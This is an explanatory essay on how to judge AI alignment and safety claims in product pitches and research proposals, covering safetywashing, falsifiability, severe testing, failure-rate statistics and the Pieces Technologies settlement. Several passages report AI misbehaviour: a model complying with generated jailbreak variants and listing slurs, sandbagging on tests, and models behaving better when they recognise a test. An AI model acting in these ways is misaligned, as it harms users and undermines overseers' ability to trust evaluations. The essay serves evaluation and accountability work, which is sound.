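# How to recognise unsubstantiated alignment claims in product pitches and research proposals

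## What is an alignment claim, and when is it unsubstantiated?

An alignment claim is a statement that an AI system has the goals and behaviour its makers intended, or that some method will produce them. Companies make such claims to sell products, and researchers make them to win funding. Narrower claims about safety properties, such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests, also count. A claim is unsubstantiated if the people making it do not have adequate evidence for it at the time.

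The alignment claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to verify. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the claims in them serve to justify releasing a model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal to a large machine-learning conference, that developers routinely withhold the material an outsider would need to check such claims.

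### Alignment, safety and capability

Researchers do not agree on what "alignment" means. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. A model can be aligned with one of these and not another. For example, a shopping assistant that steers people towards the most expensive item may be aligned with its owner's intentions but not with those of the shoppers.

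Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that some of the definitions of alignment in use are incompatible. A common one covers goals, values and behaviour. But scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so most research uses only the behaviour part. When a pitch calls a system "aligned", the word suggests something about what the system is trying to do, but the evidence is usually a record of what it did in some tests.

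The International AI Safety Report's glossary defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Capabilities are the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under given conditions. Alignment, safety and capability can vary separately. A model that follows every instruction is aligned with its user, but it is unsafe if the user wants to write malware. A misaligned model may be safe enough if it is too weak to do much.

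Safety can also come from the parts around a model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Fable 5 as a model the company has "made safe for general use". It links this to safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. So the safety claim is about the product, and it is little evidence of how the underlying model is inclined to behave.

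Capability and safety are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that a more capable system causes fewer random accidents but can do more harm when used maliciously. Training a model towards human preferences may make it avoid hazardous behaviour, and may also make it more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents (systems that use tools and act with little supervision), describes gains in capability and safety as only partially correlated. For example, how well an agent formats its requests to a tool is largely separate from how often it obeys malicious instructions planted in what it reads.

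### The usual sources of evidence

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and covers topics including weapons-related knowledge, hacking ability and honesty.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare models. MT-Bench, one of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined, has 80 conversational questions, and a language model grades the answers.

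Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail, often by searching for inputs that bring out forbidden behaviour. Testers commonly report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated test. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose each try at a harmful request works 3% of the time, independently of the others. Counting each try separately gives a rate of 3%. If the tester instead allows 50 tries per request and counts the request as broken if any of them works, the rate for the same model is 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 78%. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research which found that comparisons between systems often involve mismatches of this sort.

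### Five kinds of claim

Alignment claims differ in what would have to hold for them to be true. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | "Our assistant refuses harmful requests." | The system does this, at some rate, over some range of requests |
| Absence | "Our trading agent has no hidden goals." | Nothing of the kind exists anywhere in the system |
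| Comparison | "This is our most aligned model." | It beats the earlier models on some measure |
| Guarantee | "Our warehouse robot is provably safe." | Under stated assumptions, no input can produce the forbidden result |
| Promise | "Our method will make future models honest." "We will halt any release that fails our tests." | A future finding, or future conduct |

Claims about a model's behaviour usually leave out how often the behaviour occurs, which is the part that varies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. The claim "refuses harmful requests" would describe both models equally well.

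It is harder to show that a behaviour is absent than that it is present, because a search can miss it. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). This result covers only what the monitoring caught, so a salesperson who turned it into "the model never sandbags" would be making a much larger claim.

A claim that one model is more aligned than another needs to state how alignment was measured. The same card describes Opus 5 as "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", which limits the claim to that audit. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 invents facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Both statements can be true because the audit covers a particular set of behaviours, but a reader who overlooks that limit will believe something Anthropic did not show. A comparison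 also doesn't show how aligned a model is, since even the most aligned of several models may be poorly aligned.

A guarantee is only as good as its specification, the precise statement of the property the system is supposed to have. If a system is called "provably safe" with no specification attached, readers can't tell what anyone proved. A promise about research can fail despite honest work because the method turns out to do nothing, whereas a promise about conduct, such as halting a release, can fail because the company decides to go ahead anyway.

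Vishwarupe and colleagues draw a distinction between descriptive and normative claims that applies to all five. "The model refused 94% of the prompts in this set" describes a result, while "The model is safe enough to release" is a judgement that no percentage can establish without an argument about which failures matter and how many are tolerable. As a practical test, they suggest checking whether a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy section uses the number to argue that a model should be deployed, that it falls on one side of a risk threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate.

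### False, unsupported or too vague

Critics of an alignment claim often fail to distinguish between three complaints. For example, a hypothetical company sells a tutoring chatbot for children and states on its website that the bot "never gives unsafe advice".

The claim may be false. A parent could refute the word "never" by finding one conversation in which the bot recommended a dangerous diet.

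Or the claim may lack support. Suppose no such conversation has turned up, but the company tested the bot on only forty questions, all about road safety. Even if the bot does behave perfectly, the company had no good grounds for its claim and was right only by luck.

Or the claim may be too vague to test. If the company never defines "unsafe advice", it can dismiss any bad transcript by saying it meant something else. Nobody can judge how strong the evidence is until the claim has a clear meaning.

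A claim can also be well supported and false. The company might test ten thousand realistic conversations, find no failures, and publish a cautious estimate of the failure rate, then discover that the bot fails when children talk to it in ways nobody anticipated. The company would have made an honest mistake, which is different from making the claim without any test. US advertising law treats some claims similarly, looking at the support a seller had when making them.

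Keeping the complaints separate also protects sceptics from error. A critic who shows that the company never ran the right test has shown that the company does not know whether its bot is safe. That is a good reason to withhold trust, but it is not evidence that the bot is dangerous. A critic who says the bot is dangerous on that basis is also making an unsupported claim.

The evidence an alignment claim needs depends on whether it appears in a pitch or a proposal. A claim in a pitch is about a property the system has now. Somebody can test that system, so the natural evidence is a test result for the version on sale, in the setting where customers will use it. Bengio and colleagues recommend in the Singapore document that evaluation reports record the system version, the environment, the method of eliciting behaviour and the criteria for success, because results may depend substantially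 on all of these. A test of last year's model, or of the model without the tools the product gives it, supports a claim about a different system.

A research proposal predicts what the work will yield. The method may not exist yet, so a funder who demanded test results for it would rule out most new research. An applicant can instead offer earlier results on smaller systems, explain why the method should work, and describe the finding that would make them abandon it. A forecast becomes misleading when it is written in the present tense. For example, a startup that has trained one small model and writes "Our training method ensures honest models" on a slide is presenting a prediction as something the method already does.

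### The word "safetywashing"

Critics have a name for some claims of this sort. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed it on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The model was "greenwashing", the environmentalists' word for making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. *Safetywashing* opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which spent little on maintaining it and many millions on advertisements featuring it. (Scholl warned in a footnote that the source was a book hostile to Chevron and that the claim might be misleading.)

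Scholl expected the same thing in AI alignment. As the field drew more money and attention, more people would have reason to portray themselves or their projects as more "alignment-friendly" than they were. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every available software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl did not think this required deception. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up are surely sincere.

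Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safety-washing". One commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018, mostly on Twitter, while working on AI ethics. Scholl replied that a search before publishing had turned up little.

The meaning of "safety washing" soon shifted. A January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *beware safety washing*, applied the term to companies that mislead people into thinking a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for them. One tactic it listed was to start a safety team, feature it in publicity and give it little power. A commenter objected that the comparison with greenwashing fails because anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The term could then be used to attack people who hold a different view of the problem. For example, a researcher who finds the arguments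 about human extinction flimsy and works on preventing harm from present systems is plainly working on safety, but could still be accused of safety washing. This objection is strong when the accusation is about priorities. It is much weaker when the accusation is about a measurable claim, such as a stated refusal rate, because outsiders with access can check it much as they can check emissions.

Ren and colleagues changed the sense again in 2024. In their usage, safetywashing happens when someone misrepresents an improvement in general capability as an advance in safety, intentionally or not. For example, a team trains a larger model, its score on a "safety" benchmark rises because the benchmark mostly tracks general ability, and the team announces progress on safety. Ren and colleagues analysed existing benchmarks statistically to see how far they allow this. Scholl's sense depends on how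 people portray their work, while theirs depends on what a benchmark measures, so a company could be safetywashing in one sense but not the other. To cover all these uses, we can define safetywashing as presenting work or products as advancing AI safety when they do not, or when they mainly advance general capability.

"AI washing" is related to unsubstantiated alignment claims, but it concerns overstatements about what a product does. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) defines it as exaggerating or falsely advertising the use of AI, and gives the example of a service marketed as fully autonomous when humans do part of the work. A seller can combine AI washing with an unsubstantiated alignment claim, for instance by marketing a simple list of banned words as an "AI safety layer".

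### Why sincere people overclaim

Some unsubstantiated claims are lies, but others come from selective reporting of accurate results. For example, a team might compare its new model with the old one on ten safety benchmarks when the two are equally safe. Chance alone will put the new model ahead on about five. If the team shows only those five on a slide, the numbers will be accurate but will wrongly suggest that the new model is safer. Team members may not feel that they are hiding anything, because it is easy to blame a disappointing result on a flaw in the benchmark. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers' documents typically contain scores, summaries or selected examples, but not enough material for an outsider to rerun the test, so readers often cannot tell whether the results were reported selectively.

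Competition for funding also encourages unsubstantiated claims. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe how AI safety and AI ethics compete for scarce attention and money. They warn that people in one field may borrow the other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their methods. They classified about 3,500 papers from the two fields and found that about 95% showed essentially no engagement with the other field. Borrowed language is therefore probably less likely to be challenged, since the people best placed to object are seldom involved. Reviewers also mostly see what applicants promise, so an applicant who writes "this may help a little with one narrow problem" can lose to applicants who promise more.

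Who designs the test also matters. Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. One ordinary reason for this is that a developer has access to its model long before anyone else does. But whoever runs a test also picks the prompts, sets the pass mark and decides when to stop looking for problems. Even careful people tend to check for bugs when a model fails a test and accept the result when it passes. In-house testing can still produce results that are unflattering to the developer. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. It also reported that Claude Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated.

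## What makes a safety claim testable?

A safety claim is testable if someone can say in advance what observation would count against it and who could make that observation. Many claims are untestable only because they leave something out. A complete claim states the system and version, the property, the conditions of use, the threshold, the access a tester needs, and the result that would refute the claim.

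### Rewriting a vague claim

A company might sell banks an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts, with a brochure that says, "Our assistant robustly protects customer privacy." Almost nothing a customer could observe would clearly contradict this claim, but the company can make it testable by revising one element at a time.

"Our assistant" has to mean one particular system, because companies often change a product without changing its name. They can retrain the model, edit the standing instructions it receives or adjust the filters around it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models. DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without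 specifying which dated version produced them. All nine companies offer versioned names, so a seller can at least cite one, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one the company evaluated. The brochure now reads: "Version 3.2 of our assistant, with the instructions and filters that banks receive, robustly protects customer privacy."

The property is still unclear. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2026), from a space-engineering course, lists "robust" among the unverifiable words to keep out of specifications, along with "adequate" and "user-friendly". Adding a number doesn't help if the thing it measures is undefined. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update cut responses falling short of the company's "desired behavior" by 65–80% in conversations with distressed users. Readers can't interpret that figure until they know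 which behaviour OpenAI desired. For the bank assistant, the company could replace "robustly protects customer privacy" with "does not reveal one customer's name, address, balance or transactions to another person". This claim is much narrower, and a buyer can now see that it doesn't cover, for example, what the company itself does with the chats.

Next, the company should state the conditions of use. It might limit the claim to English text chats of up to 30 messages. It should also decide which kinds of dishonesty the claim covers. For example, it might include people who lie about who they are but exclude people who log in with a stolen password.

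"Does not reveal" also needs a threshold. If it means "never", one leak refutes it, and no amount of testing could show that it is true. The company might instead claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get another customer's details succeed. That claim is testable, but it may be too weak for some buyers. A bank that expects 50,000 such attempts a year could work out that the claim allows nearly 50 leaks, and decide not to buy.

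A threshold can be stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* page announces "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" without setting a level the model could fall short of. For biological risk, the same page refers to a defined threshold, which is whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model crossed this threshold, but activated the associated safeguards as a precaution. People can still disagree about how much help counts as meaningful, but the capability in question is clear.

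Testers also need access, including legal permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five have broader bans on competing uses that could plausibly cover benchmarking. The assistant's maker could offer independent testers a copy of the service with invented customers and allow them to publish their results.

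Finally, the company names the result that would refute the claim, such as ten or more leaks in 5,000 attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, testers would expect about five leaks, and would see ten or more by bad luck only about 3% of the time. (The number of attempts a test needs depends on the rate claimed.) The full claim is now:

> Version 3.2 of our assistant, with the instructions and filters that banks receive, reveals one customer's name, address, balance or transactions to another person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. This claim covers English text chats of up to 30 messages, including those in which people lie about who they are, but not the use of stolen passwords. Independent testers may test the claim on a copy of the service with invented customers and publish what they find. We will withdraw it if they record ten or more leaks in 5,000 attempts.

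### Falsifiability

The demand for a refuting result comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture on his early work, Popper (1957) recalls how he came to distrust some of the theories that excited students in Vienna in 1919. He once described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

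Karl Popper complained that Alfred Adler's psychological theory could explain any behaviour. If a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, Adler could say that he felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime. If another man risks his life to save the child, Adler could say that he also felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Neither case supports the theory, because the opposite behaviour would have fitted it equally well.

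Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers could check this by photographing those stars during an eclipse and comparing their positions with those in a photograph taken at night. If the shift had been absent, that would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a genuine attempt to refute the theory.

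The claim "Our model is aligned with human values" resembles Adler's theory if the model's makers can explain any behaviour afterwards. They could call the model careful when it refuses a request and helpful when it complies. Popper also warned against reinterpreting a testable theory after it fails. The assistant's maker could respond to twelve leaks by saying that the testers were not realistic users. Because such reinterpretation is always possible, Popper wanted both sides to agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory. For the same reason, a safety claim should state the conditions of use it covers.

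Critics can make untestable claims too. Popper pointed out that the negation of a testable statement need not be testable. One leak refutes the claim "This assistant never leaks." Its negation is "There is some message that will make this assistant leak," which the company has no way to refute, because after any number of failed attempts a critic can say that the right message has not been found yet. The critic can, however, prove the claim by producing the message.

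### Severe testing

A falsifiable claim can pass a test that provides little evidence for it. For example, the bank assistant could pass a test of 5,000 attempts in which every tester simply asks for a neighbour's balance. Claims about rates are also harder to test, because an assistant with a true leak rate below 1 in 1,000 could still leak ten times in 5,000 attempts by bad luck. No result strictly contradicts such a claim, so testers have to consider which results are likely if the claim is true.

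The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018) that data are not evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with the claim and had little chance of finding its flaws. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". Mayo (2024) adds that we have evidence for a claim C to the extent that it passes a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". She calls that probability the severity of the test.

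Suppose the assistant has a flaw. It never gives details to people who ask for them outright, but one time in ten it gives them to someone who pretends to be the customer's spouse. A tester who makes 200 outright requests will see no leaks. A sound assistant would produce the same result, so the test can't tell the two apart. All it rules out is an assistant so bad that it leaks to people who merely ask. Another tester makes only 50 attempts, but pretends to be a spouse each time. If the flaw is there, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 99.5%. Passing this test is good evidence that the flaw is absent, even though the test is a quarter of the size. (A model that recognises it is being tested complicates this, because it may behave better than it would with real customers.)

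Mayo describes a case in which a weakly tested model was used in trials on patients. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins at Duke University developed a model that purported to predict which chemotherapy would work for a given tumour, and more than 100 people signed up for trials based on it. A student warned that the developers had removed over half of the original samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, kept the test data separate from the training data, the predictions were no better than chance. Potti dismissed their result, saying they had not used his method.

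Mayo distinguishes poorly tested claims from improbable ones. A bank might have good reason to expect the assistant to be sound, perhaps because the same engineers built three earlier products without trouble. The claim that the assistant is sound can then be probable and still be poorly tested.

*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that severity depends on how likely the results would be if the claim were false, and that Mayo gives no general way to work this out. This matters for AI systems because they can be unsafe in many different ways. The test with 50 pretend spouses is severe for one flaw but would miss an assistant that leaks only after 25 messages. A tester therefore has to name the flaws a test was designed to catch, and a reader should treat a pass as evidence about those flaws only. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*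 (2026) applies this approach to a narrower problem, using a test designed to have a high probability of catching algorithms that fail to predict the specific thing they are supposed to.

A related dispute is whether many narrow results can add up to a broad one. According to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), Mayo holds that severe tests directly support only local claims tied to particular experiments, though enough of them can make severe tests of larger theories possible. Critics reply that if a broad claim needs every local claim to pass, it becomes less likely to pass as more local claims are added. For example, if ten independent tests each have a 95% chance of turning out as predicted, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

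Mayo gives a more encouraging example of combining evidence. If three scales all show that she has gained four pounds, and all three correctly weigh three one-pound books, the combined result is more reliable than the reading from any single scale. But the scales all measure the same thing. A company that has tested privacy, honesty and resistance to fraud once each is closer to the critics' example, and shouldn't treat three passes as strong evidence that its product is "safe".

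### How testable are published claims?

Two studies have checked the claims in system cards. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) extracted 74 claims from OpenAI's card and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed intended to satisfy.

The 74 claims are spread very unevenly across the 22 requirements. Twenty-nine bear on the requirement that GPT-5 should have little or no chemical or biological capability, while only one bears on the requirement "GPT-5 shall be fair". For that one, OpenAI names a benchmark for social bias and gives the raw results, but doesn't define fairness or say which groups or situations it means. The requirement about users who become emotionally dependent on the model contains only an intention to continue research, so there is no behaviour to test. Nine requirements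 compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for instance by requiring fewer hallucinations, and outsiders can check those only while they can still use the older models.

Khuu and colleagues wrote the 22 requirements themselves, so some of the vagueness may come from their wording. They studied a single card and did not interview its authors. Still, OpenAI's document lacks a definition of fairness, whatever requirement one derives from it.

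In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) went further and tested the models. They collected 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on three subjects: mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Three researchers judged that 29 of the claims could be tested by sending prompts to the model and reading its replies. These were 20 of the 31 claims for Opus 4.8 and 9 of the 25 for GPT-5.5.

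They then took 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and checked which of the 29 claims those prompts tested. The prompts tested 17 of the claims and missed the other 12, even though the benchmark covers the same general subjects. A company that cites a "self-harm benchmark" to support a claim about self-harm may therefore have tested something else.

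A failure to refuse would count against only 11 of the 29 claims, and the benchmark tested 9 of those. Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The researchers then used software to generate 1,836 variants and sent them all to both models. Three automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but seemed to comply with a variant.

Human checkers confirmed 19 of the 312 failures in the automated count. In 159 cases the variant no longer asked for the harmful thing, and in another 94 the model had not really complied. The checkers could not settle most of the rest. A critic who published the automated count would have reported about sixteen times as many failures as the checkers confirmed.

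The 19 failures contradicted 6 of the 9 refusal claims. That sounds damning, but a breakdown of the results makes it look less so:

| Model and subject | Refusal claims exercised | Claims contradicted | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, mental health and self-harm | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, harmful and violent content | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus 4.8, fairness and bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, harmful and violent content | 1 | 1 | 7 |
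| GPT-5.5, fairness and bias | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The number of contradicted claims is a poor guide to how often a model fails. One response from Opus 4.8 counted against four claims because the researchers had matched the same prompt to all of them, while six confirmed failures on violent content contradicted nothing because their prompts did not match either of the claims. A developer can also avoid contradiction by claiming less. GPT-5.5's four failures on bias contradicted nothing because the researchers found no claim on that subject in its card.

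Some of the matches between claims and prompts are disputable. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reports that on a question-answering test of social bias, the model sometimes declined to answer questions it had enough information to answer, and adds that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Opus 4.8 refused a SORRY-Bench request that the researchers had matched to this claim, but it listed ethnic slurs in reply to a software-generated variant of that request. Moshood and colleagues read Anthropic's words as a general claim about the model and counted the second response as a counterexample. It seems more natural to read them as a comment on the bias test, in which case the response was bad behaviour but did not contradict the claim. Without that match, the number of contradicted claims falls from six to five, four of which rest on a single response. Readers would not have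 to guess which reading is right if Anthropic had stated the conditions its claim covered.

The researchers themselves often disagreed about whether a failure to refuse would count against a claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.46 on that question and 0.56 when checking the flagged cases. They scored 0.91 on whether a sentence was a safety claim at all.

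The study could also have missed failures, because the human checkers looked only at cases that the automated judges had flagged, so 19 is not an upper limit. The researchers gave the models no standing instructions, so the results may not carry over to products that add instructions and filters. Because the search was limited, they are right to report "no counterexample observed" for the three claims that survived rather than calling them verified.

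### Claims that outsiders cannot test

The researchers could not test 27 of the 56 claims with prompts. Eighteen concerned internal behaviour that users can't observe or evaluations that they can't repeat. Six were about one component in isolation, such as a filter that users encounter only in combination with the model. For the other three, the researchers couldn't think of a prompt that would objectively confirm or contradict the claim.

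Most of the 27 may still be testable by somebody. If a developer says that it removed instructions for making weapons from its training data, talking to the model can't confirm or refute this, because the model might have worked out the information from other sources. But an employee or auditor with access to the data could search it. Similarly, an engineer can send requests straight to a filter and count what gets through. So "untestable" is incomplete unless we say who would do the testing. This matters to buyers, who have to take someone else's word for any claim that only insiders can check.

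Some safety claims are untestable only because outsiders lack a tool for checking them. Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who records the code can later confirm that the same version is still running. Outsiders cannot confirm this at the nine model developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample.

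Other claims, such as "Our trading agent has no hidden goals," are untestable at present because scientists know so little about the goals of today's systems. Popper held that an untestable claim could still be meaningful, and complained that other philosophers had mistaken his test of scientific status for a test of meaning. He thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths, and that an untestable idea could be important and later become testable. Until it did, he thought, no one could claim that empirical evidence supported it.

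The same rule applies to claims about hidden goals. A researcher can reasonably propose to study them, and could make part of the problem testable now. For example, they could train a hidden goal into a small model and check whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. A company that tells customers its agent has no hidden goals is claiming something it has no way of knowing.

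## How much testing does a claimed failure rate need?

A test without failures only puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, so it can't show that the system never fails. More trials lower the limit. Supporting a claim that a product fails less than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

### The rule of three

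Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial influences another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could be before such a clean result becomes surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the tester solves

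(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The calculation also works in reverse. After n trials with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, so 1,000 clean trials support "below 0.3%" and nothing stronger. The 95% describes the method. A system that failed exactly 0.3% of the time would still pass 1,000 trials about one time in twenty. To reduce that chance to 1% for a claimed failure rate of p, the tester needs about 4.6/p trials.

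Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which physicians gave feedback on 100 patient summaries written with AI and reported no severe harm. That is encouraging, but a system that produced a severely harmful summary 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 100.

Supporting a claimed failure rate takes more trials if a failure turns up during testing, or if the people checking the outputs miss some failures. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed for 95% confidence.

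| Claimed failure rate | No failures found | One failure found | No failures found, but checkers catch only 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 500 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 50,000 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 500,000 |

The one-failure column shows the number of trials, about 4.74/p, at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%. The last column is for checkers who catch 60% of failures. They record failures at a rate of 0.6p, so the tester needs 3/(0.6p) trials.

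A company should fix the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans 300,000 trials, finds one failure, and extends the test to 474,000. A product that fails exactly 1 time in 100,000 now has two chances to pass, so it will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks. A model that gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. But if the concern is a harm that occurs 1 time in 100, 299 prompts without a harmful reply are enough, and seven of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed have nearly that many prompts or more. So it is also wrong to dismiss every clean benchmark result as meaningless.

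Showing that one model fails less often than another takes more data than showing that a model's failure rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that a test needs roughly 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. When failures are rarer, testing may find none in either model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem with a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Two thousand runs of each version typically produce no failures, so nobody can tell from the results whether the training made failures rarer.

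### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement by an AI model. According to the table, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support that figure, or about 474,000 if it found one. If its checkers caught only 60% of severe hallucinations, it would need to check about 500,000 summaries and find none.

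The company had enough summaries for such a test. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million within seven months of going live. By September 2024 the total had passed 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, fewer than about 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination. The 2023 announcement had put the rate at less than 0.1%, which would allow up to 5,400. The later claim needs a hundred times as much evidence as the earlier one, but the two don't contradict each other, since the product may have improved and a rate below 1 in 100,000 is also below 0.1%.

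Checking the summaries takes the most work. If a physician spent five minutes on each, 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random and has a second AI system compare them with the medical records. A physician then reviews the ones it flags as possibly containing a severe hallucination.

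This saves a lot of work but, as in Moshood and colleagues' tests of system-card claims, nobody reviews the failures that the automated check misses. The advertised rate therefore depends on the share of severe hallucinations that the second system catches. The company could estimate that share by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many the system flags, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

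A hospital also needs to know whether "severe hallucination" includes omissions. In the Stanford study, physicians found omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The one summary that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm didn't mention that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, though independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk. A rate that counts only invented statements would miss an error like that.

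On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's office announced an agreement with Pieces in a press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*. The office alleged that the company had made false and misleading statements about the accuracy and safety of its products, which at least four major Texas hospitals were using. It said its investigation had found the advertised metrics "likely inaccurate".

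The agreement carries no financial penalty and lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. If the company advertises a metric, it must either disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known limitations and risks, as The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* explains.

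Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. According to the company, the press release misrepresented the agreement, which does not mention the safety of its products. It also said the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries.

The public record does not establish the true rate. Neither the press release nor the company's public statements give the number of summaries checked, the number of severe hallucinations found or the share that the second AI system misses. An outsider with those three numbers could quickly check whether the evidence supported the claim. Without them, neither the settlement nor the company's denial shows whether the software often makes severe errors.

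### What breaks the formula

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Tests of AI systems often meet neither condition.

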